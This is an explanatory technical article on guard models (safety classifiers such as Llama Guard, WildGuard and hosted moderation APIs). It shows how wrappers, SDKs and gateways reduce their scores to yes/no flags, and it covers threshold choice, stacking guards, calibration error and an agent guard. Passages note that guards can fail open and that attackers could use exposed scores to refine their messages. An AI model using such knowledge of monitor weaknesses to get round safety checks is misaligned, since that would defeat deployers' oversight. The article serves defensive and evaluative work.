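# How the meaning of guard model outputs is lost in wrappers, SDKs and APIs

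## Guard models and the software between them and a decision

A guard model is a classifier that checks whether a safety policy allows the input or output of another AI system. Companies run guards beside chatbots and agents to catch what the main model's training may miss, such as a request for help with fraud or a reply that encourages self-harm. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, says a guard's one job is to decide whether content is safe and, if it is not, which policy it breaks. An input guard checks the user's message before the main model receives it, and an output guard checks the reply before the user sees it. Some products use only one of the two.

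A guard model outputs text or numbers, and other software turns that output into an action, such as letting a message through, stopping it or sending it to a person. This software usually has several layers, often from different organisations, and any layer can pass on less information than it received. The deployer (the organisation that puts the AI system into use and answers for its settings) receives only the information that every layer has kept.

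The formal literature tends to leave out the software between a guard model and a decision. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), defines a guardrail as a function that takes a prompt, a response or the main model's internal features and returns either "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", a stock apology replaces the response. The survey uses this definition to count how many attacks get through, and two values are enough for that. But the function has no value for a close call or for a failure to return anything.

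### What comes out of a guard

Meta's Llama Guard, from December 2023, is a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, a general language model, fine-tuned to classify conversations (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). Its output is text, with "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. After "unsafe", a second line lists codes for the violated categories, such as O3 for criminal planning.

Behind the word there is a number. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability, and then picking one. In Llama Guard's vocabulary "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the verdict depends on the first pick alone, and Inan and colleagues read the classifier's score from the probability at that position. If $z_t$ is the model's raw output, or logit, for token $t$, then

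$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{\sum_t e^{z_t}}$$

The model card for a later version, listed in Microsoft's catalogue as *Llama Guard 3 8B*, gives the same formula and then applies a threshold to get a yes or a no. A score of 0.8 means that 80% of items with that score are violations only if the scores are calibrated, which the formula does not guarantee.

Getting a probability score from Llama Guard takes some effort. In *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the working answer is a few lines of code that run the model directly, convert its logits to probabilities and pick out two entries by their position in the vocabulary. The person who posted the code only presumes that one of those positions stands for "safe". The method also needs the model's logits, which a developer who receives finished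 text from a server does not have.

Other guards also output their verdicts as words. WildGuard, from the research institute AI2, gives three yes-or-no judgements: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy from the deployer, writes out its reasoning about the case and ends with a label. IBM's Granite Guardian puts a "yes" or a "no", not a number, inside tags named "score".

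Hosted moderation services are more likely to return real numbers. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), that model returns one overall flag, a flag and a score for each category, and, where relevant, whether text or an image triggered the category. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests starting with the overall flag and turning to the categories and scores for logging, routing, audit trails and human review. When Inan and colleagues compared services of this type with Llama Guard, they reduced each set of category scores to its largest member,

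$$\hat{y}_i = \max_{c}\, \hat{y}_{c,i}$$

where $\hat{y}_{c,i}$ is the score of item $i$ in category $c$. For a benchmark that is a sensible summary, though a reader of $\hat{y}_i$ alone cannot say which category produced it. Microsoft's Azure service adds another kind of number, a severity level, which grades how bad the content is and not how likely it is to break a rule. A severity of 2 and a probability of 0.2 do not sit on one scale.

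Anyone who wants to compare guards has to reduce their different outputs to a common form. Artificial Analysis sent the same 7,232 prompts to each guard in its test. Some guards returned compact JSON, others returned "harmful" or "unharmful", and others returned yes-or-no "scores". Artificial Analysis parsed every output into a single binary label.

### The layers, from template to auditor

The first layer is the prompt template, which assembles the guard's input before the model runs. For Llama Guard, this input contains an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, a numbered list of forbidden categories with their rules, the conversation, and the required answer format. In training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from the prompt and changed the example's label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the categories it was given. A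 deployer whose template omits self-harm should therefore expect "safe" for a message about self-harm, which is the correct answer under the listed categories.

The guard model runs next, and an output parser then converts its text into something a program can test, such as a true/false value or a list of codes. A wrapper library surrounds the template, model and parser so that the developer makes one function call and gets one type of result.

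A gateway, which is a server between a company's applications and its model providers, may sit above the library. Companies put guards there so that the same checks cover every application and teams don't have to install their own. TrueFoundry, a gateway vendor, documents such a set-up, in which the guard's own model calls appear in the same dashboards as other traffic. Replies at this level can be very short. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* gives an example in which a server returns "success" or "blocked", once overall and once for each check it ran.

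The application then decides what the user sees, and a log stores whatever the developers chose to record. The auditor, who may be a colleague, a regulator or an outside investigator, comes in afterwards and has little besides the log to work from. Few deployments use a separate product for every layer. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, the library behind Red Hat's server, covers most of the layers.

### Why developers want one interface

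Mozilla.ai, a company that builds open-source tools for AI agents, makes any-guardrail, a wrapper library that puts many guards behind one Python function. *Introducing any-guardrail* explains that most guards come with their own pre-processing, inference and post-processing, which makes it hard for researchers and practitioners to test which one suits them. A single guard usually covers only some harms, and its categories may not fit a particular business, so it is useful to be able to switch. With any-guardrail, switching means changing a name and perhaps a few parameters. The announcement's sample program prints one field of the result, `valid`, which is true or false.

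The library's *Types* page shows that the full result also has fields for a score, an explanation, flagged stretches of text, the model's identifier and the raw response, plus a list of categories that can each have a score or a severity. The page describes the result as one structure for every guard, "so application code can swap guardrails without changes".

The contents of those fields differ between guards. The *OpenAI Moderation* page lists the highest category score, every individual category score and the complete raw response. For Llama Guard 3, any-guardrail's page, also titled *Llama Guard*, lists the verdict, the category codes, the generated text, the token counts and a score of `None`. According to the *WildGuard* and *gpt-oss-safeguard* pages, the score is also empty for those models because they emit discrete verdicts. That reason is weaker for Llama Guard, whose makers explain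 how to read a score from the first token.

An empty field is still better than an invented number, since the caller can see that it is empty. But code that relies on `score` will work with one guard and break with another, so developers who want to be able to switch guards have an incentive to rely only on `valid`.

### Six facts behind a verdict

Interpreting a guard's output requires six facts: the score, the threshold, the policy, the coverage, the model version, and whether the check ran. Together, these facts make up the output's safety semantics.

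The score is the number, if any, attached to the verdict. The threshold is the cutoff that turned the score into a verdict. If higher scores mean greater risk, a message that scores 0.6 is blocked at a threshold of 0.5 but allowed at 0.7. The policy is the written rules and category definitions the guard applied. Coverage is the parts of the exchange the guard examined, such as only the last message, the whole conversation, or the reply but not the tool calls that led to it.

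Anyone reading an old log needs to know which model version produced each output, because the same category code can mean different things in different models. In Llama Guard 3, S14 stands for code interpreter abuse. In the prompts that Artificial Analysis reproduces for two NVIDIA guards, S14 means "Other" in one and "Manipulation" in the other. A record that holds only "unsafe, S14" could refer to any of the three.

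The last fact is the easiest to overlook, because a check that never happened can look like a pass. Some software fails open, meaning it lets content through when the guard gives no usable answer. Even when nothing goes wrong, a pass may not mean that anything was checked. NVIDIA's *Checking Messages Against Rails* warns that on one of NeMo's two engines, the status "PASSED" includes cases with no text to check.

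### Llama Guard inside NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source library for putting checks, which it calls rails, around a language model. *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (Geada, 2026) defines a rail at its simplest as a function that returns yes or no. The library's handling of Llama Guard, described for version 0.22 in NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration*, is an example of how a probability becomes a yes or no.

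The deployer first specifies a server that runs Llama Guard and writes two prompt templates, one for user messages and one for replies. NVIDIA's sample has dots in place of the category rules, so the deployer decides the policy.

Llama Guard then computes its probabilities, and the server picks a token. If the server always picks the most likely token, it outputs "unsafe" only when that word is more probable than "safe". This sets a threshold of about 0.5 when the two words share nearly all the probability, so messages with "unsafe" probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01 both come out as "safe". NeMo's closely related content-safety rail works this way. In its version 0.18 source code, NVIDIA sets the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of token, to $10^{-20}$.

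The parser in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.llama_guard.actions* takes only the text, as a single string, and returns a true-or-false value and an optional list of violated policies. It does not return a score. The surrounding code returns the two values as `allowed` and `policy_violations`.

The result then goes to the sample flow, a short script that controls what the chatbot does with it. The flow copies both values into variables but tests only `allowed`. If `allowed` is false, the bot refuses and the flow stops. Nothing in the sample uses the list of violations.

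The default refusal is "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that", and NVIDIA's *Generation Options Reference* shows that it is returned as an ordinary assistant message. From the message alone, an application cannot reliably tell whether the refusal came from a guard or the main model. NVIDIA's *Logging and Debugging Guardrails Generated Responses* describes options, which the developer must switch on, that return the activated rails and the prompt and completion of each model call. From these, the developer can recover the policy text and the guard's exact output, but not a probability that was never requested from the model server.

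| Step | What remains | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Policy text, conversation, whose messages to judge | Nothing yet |
| First-token probabilities | A number for "safe" and one for "unsafe" | The policy text, which stays in the prompt |
| Generated text | One word, plus category codes if "unsafe" | The probabilities |
| Parser and action | `allowed` and `policy_violations` | The guard's own wording |
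| Sample flow | Refuse or continue | The category codes |
| Default reply to the application | An assistant message | Any explicit sign that a guard ran |

Newer releases have changed the middle of this chain. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 introduce a structured result, `RailOutcome`, whose decision is allow, block, or transform (rewrite the content). According to NVIDIA's *Rail Manifest Reference*, every action that a built-in rail declares must return a `RailOutcome`, and *Rail Engine Support* lists the Llama Guard checks among the built-in rails. One reason for the change was confusion under the old convention, in which some functions returned true for safe content and others returned true for content to block.

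A `RailOutcome` can also carry a reason and free-form metadata, and one example in NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* stores a score with its threshold of 0.7. This is an improvement, but an action can omit these details and return only "allow". An application that runs a standalone check still receives only three fields: the status, the content and the name of the rail that blocked, if one did.

### The pharmacy chatbot

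In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy runs a chatbot with an input guard, and a user asks how many sleeping tablets are dangerous. The guard scores the message at 0.30 for self-harm. The wrapper's default threshold is 0.5, so the message passes, and the application receives only the word "allowed".

The question is hard to judge because it could come from a parent who has found an open packet, a patient who took a second dose by mistake, or someone who is thinking about suicide. Meta's published self-harm rules for Llama Guard depend on this difference, which may not be clear from one sentence by a stranger. The rules permit general information about self-harm but forbid information about methods. For people who express or imply a wish to harm themselves, they allow only appropriate health resources.

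Guards may also have had few such cases in their training data. Inan and colleagues labelled 13,997 prompts for the first Llama Guard, and 89 of them fell under suicide and self-harm, the fewest of any category.

So 0.30 is a defensible score, and letting the message through may well be right. A pharmacist who saw the score might still want the reply to include a helpline, or might want to read the conversation. But the application can't show the score, because it received only "allowed". It would have received the same result if the user had asked when the shop closes and the guard had scored that question at 0.001.

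## What is lost when a score becomes a yes or no

The pharmacy's guard gave the question about sleeping tablets a score of 0.30, but the chatbot received only the word "allowed". How much the pharmacy loses by this depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A false block stops a harmless message, which annoys a customer or leaves someone without an answer they needed, while a miss lets a harmful message through. Once a deployer has decided how bad a miss is compared with a false block, it can use simple arithmetic to find the best threshold and how much it loses by not having the score.

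### The threshold that costs least

Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that a message breaks the policy, $C_{fb}$ the cost of a false block and $C_{miss}$ the cost of a miss. Blocking is a mistake only if the message is harmless, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{fb}$. Letting the message through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so that costs $p\,C_{miss}$ on average. Blocking is therefore cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_{fb} < p\,C_{miss}$, which rearranges to

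$$p > \frac{C_{fb}}{C_{fb}+C_{miss}}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version that also counts the downsides of correct decisions, such as having a person review every blocked message. If only mistakes have downsides, the threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful block. A deployer who thinks they are equally bad should block messages that score above 0.5. A deployer who thinks a miss is nine times as bad should block above 0.1, and will knowingly stop many messages that are probably fine. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

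The card example also shows that one organisation may need many thresholds. In Elkan's figures, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a genuine one costs $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $20 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 34%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. A chatbot's operator may also need different thresholds if missing a suicidal message is much worse than missing an insult.

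### Two deployers and one guard

Suppose a guard model with calibrated scores checks 1,000 messages and gives each message one of three scores. Because the scores are calibrated, each score equals the fraction of messages with that score that are harmful.

| Score | Messages | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 45 | 105 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 875 |

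Deployer A assigns a loss of 1 to either mistake, so its threshold is 0.5 and it blocks only the 50 messages that score 0.80. Ten of those are harmless, and 85 harmful messages in the other two groups get through, so A's total loss is 10 + 85 = 95.

The pharmacy also counts a false block as a loss of 1, but it counts a miss as a loss of 9, so its threshold is 0.1. It therefore blocks the 0.30 group as well, which results in 115 false blocks and 40 misses. Its total loss is 115 + (40 × 9) = 475.

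Suppose the vendor replaces the score with a flag that is on above 0.5. Deployer A still loses 95, because 0.5 is the threshold A wanted. The pharmacy sees 50 flagged messages and 950 unflagged ones, and can't pick out the 150 it was worried about.

| The pharmacy's rule | False blocks | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With scores: block 0.30 and 0.80 | 115 | 40 | 115 + 360 = 475 |
| With the flag: block flagged messages | 10 | 85 | 10 + 765 = 775 |
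| Block everything | 875 | 0 | 875 |
| Allow everything | 0 | 125 | 1,125 |

Its best choice now has a loss of 775, 300 more than before. The whole difference comes from the middle group, where blocking has a loss of 105 and letting everything through has a loss of 45 × 9 = 405.

If the vendor moved its cutoff to 0.1, the pharmacy would get back to 475, but A would be worse off. A would see 200 flagged messages, 85 harmful and 115 harmless. It would lose more by blocking them all than by allowing them, so it would do best to ignore the guard and lose 125 instead of 95.

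With a cutoff of 0.5, the flag is as good as the score for a deployer who counts a miss as less than about 2.3 false blocks. It is also as good for one who counts a miss as more than 19, because that deployer would block everything even with the scores. Deployers in between lose something by having only the flag. For one who counts a miss as 11 false blocks, the flag is useless, because the best rule is to block all 1,000 messages whatever the flag. That gives a loss equivalent to 875 false blocks, compared with 555 using the scores.

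A real pharmacy can also have a person review messages. Suppose a pharmacist always judges messages correctly, at a cost of 0.5 per message. With scores, the pharmacy sends the middle 150 messages to the pharmacist, blocks the top 50 and allows the rest, for a total cost of 75 + 10 + 360 = 445. With only the flag, the lowest-cost rule is to block the 50 flagged messages and send the other 950 to the pharmacist, for a total of 475 + 10 = 485. The calculated cost is only 40 higher, but the pharmacist has to read 950 messages instead of 150.

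### Blackwell's theorem

This example is a case of a general result in statistics. The statistician David Blackwell used the word "experiment" for anything that produces a signal whose probabilities depend on an unknown truth. For a guard, the truth is whether the message is harmful, and the signal is the guard's output. A garbling is a new signal made from an old one by a rule that uses no other information about the truth. The rule may involve chance, but applying a threshold is a garbling that doesn't.

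The matrix rows below stand for harmful and harmless messages. The columns of the first matrix are the three scores, and the columns of the result are "unflagged" and "flagged".

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.32&0.36&0.32\\0.869&0.120&0.011\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.68&0.32\\0.989&0.011\end{pmatrix}$$

The middle matrix represents the wrapper. No matrix of probabilities can undo it, because that matrix would have to divide all unflagged messages among the original scores in the same proportions, and the correct proportions differ for harmful and harmless messages.

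According to the theorem, one signal is at least as useful as another to every rational decision-maker, whatever the available actions and their consequences, exactly when the other is a garbling of it. The easy half is that a garbling is never more useful than the original. Anyone who has the score can work out the flag and do whatever a flag-user would do, so having the score can't leave a rational user worse off. The harder half is that if one signal is at least as useful as another in every decision problem, the other must be a garbling of it. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the easy half in general and the harder half for two possible truths, which is all that "harmful or harmless" requires. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the general result and removed a restriction to signals with finitely many values. With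 two possible truths, the better signal allows a miss rate at least as low as the other's at every rate of false blocks.

The theorem permits ties, and deployer A is one. To see when they happen, write $t$ for a deployer's threshold. Compared with allowing a message, blocking it saves

$$p\,C_{miss}-(1-p)\,C_{fb}=(C_{fb}+C_{miss})(p-t)$$

A sensible deployer blocks a message only when $p>t$, so the guard's total value is $(C_{fb}+C_{miss})$ times the sum of $\max(p-t,\,0)$ over all messages. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* uses the same function to rank signals. When there are only two possible truths, it is enough to compare the function's average at every $t$.

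For the pharmacy, the scores are worth 10 × (150 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.7) = 650, because they reduce its loss from 1,125, if it allowed everything, to 475. The flag merges the two lower groups into one group of 950 messages, of which 8.9% are harmful. That is just under the pharmacy's threshold, so the pharmacy would allow all of them and the guard's value falls to 350. Both groups were already below A's threshold, so merging them changes nothing for A.

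A garbled output is therefore as useful to a deployer as the original score only when one action is best for all the cases that the output groups together. Coarse outputs can meet this condition. Three levels, "low", "medium" and "high", would have served A and the pharmacy as well as exact scores did. A chatbot must eventually either answer or refuse, so somebody has to turn the score into a yes or no, and it should be somebody who knows how bad each kind of mistake would be.

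### Where the theorem stops

Blackwell assumes that the decision-maker knows how the signal relates to the truth. A deployer may not know this, and then a score can do harm. If the guard were miscalibrated and only 3 of the 150 messages scored at 0.30 were harmful, a pharmacy that trusted the score would block all 150, for a loss of 147. With only the yes-or-no flag, it would have let them through, for a loss of 27.

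This is a fair argument for sensible defaults, but a weak one for hiding the number, because the deployer needs the number to correct the mistake. Elkan notes that some classifiers produce probabilities that are too extreme and still tend to rank cases correctly, and recommends finding the working threshold by experiment. Elkan also shows how to correct a probability when harmful cases become rarer or more common but otherwise look the same. If $b$ is the old share of harmful cases and $b'$ the new one, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

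$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

In the example, 12.5% of messages are harmful. If only 2% of messages from the pharmacy's own customers are harmful, a score of 0.30 should become about 0.06, and the pharmacy should let the message through. A pharmacy that receives only a flag can't make that correction for individual messages.

Choosing a new threshold helps only if the score ranks messages by what the deployer cares about. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FlexGuard* with a benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt–response pairs, sorted into five levels of severity. Strict rules count everything except the benign items as violations, while loose rules count only the two worst levels. For guards that output "safe" or "unsafe", they recovered a probability from the logits and picked a separate threshold for each set of rules. They measured F1,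 which combines the share of flagged items that are violations with the share of violations that are flagged.

To tolerate mild cases, a deployer needs a score that tracks severity. Even with tuned thresholds, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.01 under strict rules to 67.06 under loose ones. Part of that fall occurs because violations make up half the benchmark under strict rules but only a quarter under loose ones, and rarer violations lower F1. But FlexGuard, which Ding and colleagues trained to score severity from 0 to 100, fell only from 83.99 to 78.26 on the same prompts. Llama Guard 3 scored 66.67 under strict rules, the same as a rule that flags every prompt, so access to its probability helped very little there.

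The theorem also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour in response to the signal. Attackers who can see exact scores can use them to refine their messages, which is a reason to keep scores from users, though not from the deployer. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) notes that, for single decisions, no wrapper can beat the best trade-off that a guard's information allows. But that trade-off no longer fully describes the effect of blocking once a block changes what an agent tries next.

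### Several flags at once

Deployers often run several guards and block a message if any of them flags it, a rule that programmers call OR. Each guard adds its own false blocks. If guard $i$ wrongly flags a share $\phi_i$ of harmless messages, and the guards err independently, the combined rate is

$$1-\prod_i (1-\phi_i)$$

If five guards each wrongly block 2% of harmless messages, and their errors are independent, together they block $1-0.98^5$, or 9.6%. On 1,000 harmless messages, that is about 96 false blocks, compared with 20 for one guard.

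The combined rate depends on how correlated the guards' errors are. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the formula and bounds for this rate, which is at least the largest single rate and at most the sum of all of them. For the five guards, this means 2% if they all err on the same messages and 10% if no two err on the same message. Independent errors give a rate close to that maximum.

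Guards that wrongly block the same harmless messages may well miss the same harmful ones too, which makes combining them less useful. If five guards each miss 20% of harmful messages, together they miss 0.03% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if their misses are identical. A deployer wants guards that agree about harmless messages and miss different harmful ones. Published accuracy figures for single guards can't show whether a set does this, so the deployer has to run the whole set on the same traffic. Combining separate measurements can mislead even when overlaps are counted, because the checks may affect each other. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) estimated a false-refusal rate of 60% for a stack of seven safeguards from separate measurements, but found 83% when the stack was assembled.

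A deployer who has scores can reduce the extra false blocks by raising each guard's threshold. To keep the combined false block rate at 2% with five guards, each has to run at about 0.4%, and each will then miss more. If the guards return only fixed flags, the deployer can't change the thresholds and can only drop a guard or require more flags before blocking.

Reducing scores to flags also discards evidence from scores just below the cutoff, which can add up across guards. Suppose two guards each give a message 0.45, in traffic where 12.5% of messages are harmful. Each score alone raises the odds of harm from 1/7 to about 0.82, a factor of 5.7. If the guards' errors are independent, the two scores together multiply the odds by about 33, raising the probability of harm to 82%. If one guard is effectively a copy of the other, the probability stays at 45%. In both cases, neither guard flags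 the message at a cutoff of 0.5, so no rule based on counting flags can catch it.

### Safety Sentry's curve

An interface that hides the score also limits what researchers can measure. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) presents a guard for AI agents, which act by calling tools such as email or file storage. Before each tool call, the guard chooses whether to execute the action, ask the user or refuse. It bases this choice on the task, the earlier steps and any stored notes on the user's preferences, because a cautious user may want to be asked about an action that another user has already permitted.

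The model writes some reasoning and then one of three special tokens, whose probabilities are $p_E$ (execute), $p_A$ (ask) and $p_R$ (refuse). If "refuse" is the most likely, the guard refuses, and no setting can override that. Otherwise it computes

$$q_E=\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_A}$$

and executes the action if $q_E$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. If not, it asks. Raising $\tau$ produces more questions and fewer unapproved actions, without retraining.

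Chen and colleagues made the guard by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,767 labelled steps, about half of them from business software running on their own servers. On 1,436 test steps, with $\tau$ at 0.68, the guard was right 91.0% of the time. It asked in 5.1% of the cases where it should have executed, and executed in 5.0% of the cases where it should have asked. The same Qwen model was right 52.0% of the time before fine-tuning, and Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other models, was right 72.7% of the time. None of the other models had trained on this task, so much of the gap reflects the training data. On an email service kept out of training, the guard's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 was smaller, at 85.4% to 80.8%.

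By varying the threshold $\tau$ across its range, Chen and colleagues could plot Safety Sentry's needless questions against its unapproved actions. They could also find the setting that gave the lowest sum of the two error rates for each service: 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a ticketing system. This rule gives no extra weight to mistakes with passwords, although they present the settings as matching the services' levels of risk. The settings differ because the model's scores and the correct answers are distributed differently in each service. A deployer who also considered how serious each kind of error is would have to adjust $\tau$ again.

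Each rival model appears on the same plot as a single point. Chen and colleagues explain that closed APIs don't give access to the first-token logits, so there was no threshold to sweep. That doesn't explain why the open-weight models in the comparison also appear as points, since anyone who runs them can read their logits. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard platform that lets deployers adjust a threshold on this kind of first-token probability. The paper says that Qwen3Guard, with its fixed labels, can't be tuned continuously, but Ding and colleagues tuned it using its logits.

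The curve passes below and to the left of every point, so for each rival there is some $\tau$ at which Safety Sentry makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. The result is valid, but it compares a guard at its best setting with models at the only setting available. GPT-5.5, for example, asked needlessly in 8.3% of cases and acted without asking in 27.5%. A hospital might accept more questions in return for fewer unapproved actions, but GPT-5.5's single point doesn't show how many more it would take.

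## What a confidence score means and how wrappers change it

A curve like Safety Sentry's requires only that the scores put cases in the right order. The pharmacy's threshold of 0.1 requires the score to be the probability that a message breaks the policy, because the threshold comes from a formula that uses the score that way. Many guards and wrappers return a number between 0 and 1, but it is often not that probability.

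### Four kinds of number

A score of 0.8 can mean at least four things. If it is a calibrated probability, about 80% of the items with that score break the policy. If it is a severity, the content is seriously harmful, but the number doesn't show how sure the guard is. It may be a judge model's rating on a rubric, such as a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous), that a wrapper has rescaled to between 0 and 1. Or it may only rank items, so an item at 0.8 is riskier than one at 0.7, but the size of the gap has no fixed meaning. A ranking is still enough to pick the day's 50 riskiest messages for a pharmacist to read.

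The difference between confidence and severity matters most when content is certainly mild or possibly serious. Suppose one user calls the pharmacist an idiot and another asks how many sleeping tablets are dangerous. The pharmacy considers a missed insult no worse than a false block, but a missed suicide plan 50 times worse than a false block.

| Message | Probability of a violation | Severity if it is one | Loss from a miss | Expected loss if allowed |
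|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Tablets | 0.30 | 0.9 | 50 | 15 |

Ranking by probability alone wrongly puts the insult first. Ranking by severity alone gets the order right here, but the severity would still be 0.9 if the chance of a suicide plan were one in a thousand, and then the pharmacy should answer the question. The pharmacy needs both numbers because the right threshold on the probability depends on how severe a miss would be.

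Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the Gemini API, illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences. "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe, while "The robot slashed me up" might be more severe. The Gemini API blocks on probability alone. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a different service, which returns a probability and a severity for each category, both between 0 and 1. In its sample of a blocked reply, dangerous content has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43. By default, the Cloud API blocks a reply if either number reaches the chosen level, but the Cloud console uses only the probability. When both are set to block only "high" content, the API can therefore block a reply with low probability and high severity, while the console lets it through.

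Microsoft's Azure service returns a severity score. Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* defines severity by the consequences of showing the content, on a scale from 0 to 7 that a developer can reduce to 0, 2, 4 and 6. For its Foundry platform, Microsoft labels the levels "safe", "low", "medium" and "high", and gives "I hate you! You are so stupid" as an example of low-severity hate. The message is clearly hostile, so a guard can assign a very high probability that it is hate and still return "low" for severity.

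Amazon's Bedrock service uses nearly the same words for likelihood. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "HIGH" confidence in the hate category means that the statement is very likely to be hateful. The Foundry example could therefore correctly be rated "low" on Azure and "HIGH" on Bedrock. Bedrock returns the level as a word, according to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* reference, so a deployer can't compare it with a numeric threshold such as 0.1.

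Setting names also cause confusion. A "High" filter strength on Bedrock blocks content even when the filter has low confidence that it is harmful. On Foundry, a "High" threshold flags only the most severe content, but Microsoft's table calls it the "most restrictive setting". Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, reported spending four hours with Azure support, whose staff were also unsure which way the setting worked.

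### Expected calibration error

To find out whether a score is a usable probability, an evaluator compares it with how often the guard is right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It uses the guard's confidence in its own verdict, so a message with a 0.1 probability of being unsafe counts as a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 0.9. The evaluator sorts $N$ verdicts by confidence into $M$ groups, or bins, and computes

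$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Here is an example with 100 verdicts.

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Gap | Share of verdicts × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 (85%) | 0.10 | 0.060 |
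| 0.75 | 30 | 18 (60%) | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 6 (60%) | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The ECE is 0.11. This guard is overconfident in the first two bins and slightly underconfident in the third, and the formula counts both as errors.

A guard can have a low ECE without being useful. If 12.5% of messages are harmful and a guard gives every message a harm score of 0.125, it labels every message safe with a confidence of 0.875 and is right 87.5% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its scores don't distinguish harmful messages from safe ones.

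Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose a guard gives 50 "unsafe" and 50 "safe" verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.9. If 40 of the "unsafe" verdicts and all of the "safe" ones are correct, 90% of the verdicts in the bin are correct and the ECE is again zero. But only 80% of the messages with a 0.9 probability of harm were harmful, and none of those with a 0.1 probability were. The pharmacy's threshold is 0.1, so it should check the scores near 0.1 and not rely on an average over all scores.

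### Reading a score from a word

To get a score from a guard that outputs words, *OpenGuardrails* takes the first-token logits for "safe" and "unsafe" and computes

$$p_{\text{unsafe}}=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}+e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}}-z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

The score depends only on the gap between the "safe" and "unsafe" logits, while Llama Guard's own formula divides by the total over the whole vocabulary. If "safe" and "unsafe" each have 30% of the probability and other words share the other 40%, Llama Guard's formula gives 0.30 and the two-logit formula gives 0.50. Two wrappers around the same guard can therefore report different scores for the same message.

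Any pair of logits can be converted to a number between 0 and 1, whether or not that number is calibrated. Training rewards a guard for putting as much probability as possible on the annotators' label, so its confidence on training examples can keep rising without its accuracy on new messages improving.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the size of the problem in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested two-label scores of this kind from nine open guards on 12 public datasets. They left out hosted services such as OpenAI's because they could not simply read those services' scores as probabilities.

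Six of the nine guards classify prompts, and their average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. All nine classify replies, with average ECEs from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a Llama-based classifier from the HarmBench project. Liu and colleagues consider any ECE above 10% poor. The guards were mostly overconfident. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%.

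The averages hide large differences between datasets. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%, so a guard can classify well and still produce unreliable probabilities. Calibration also depended on which model wrote the replies. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on replies by Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies by Solar. Replacing a chatbot's main model may therefore change what the guard's scores mean, even if the guard stays the same.

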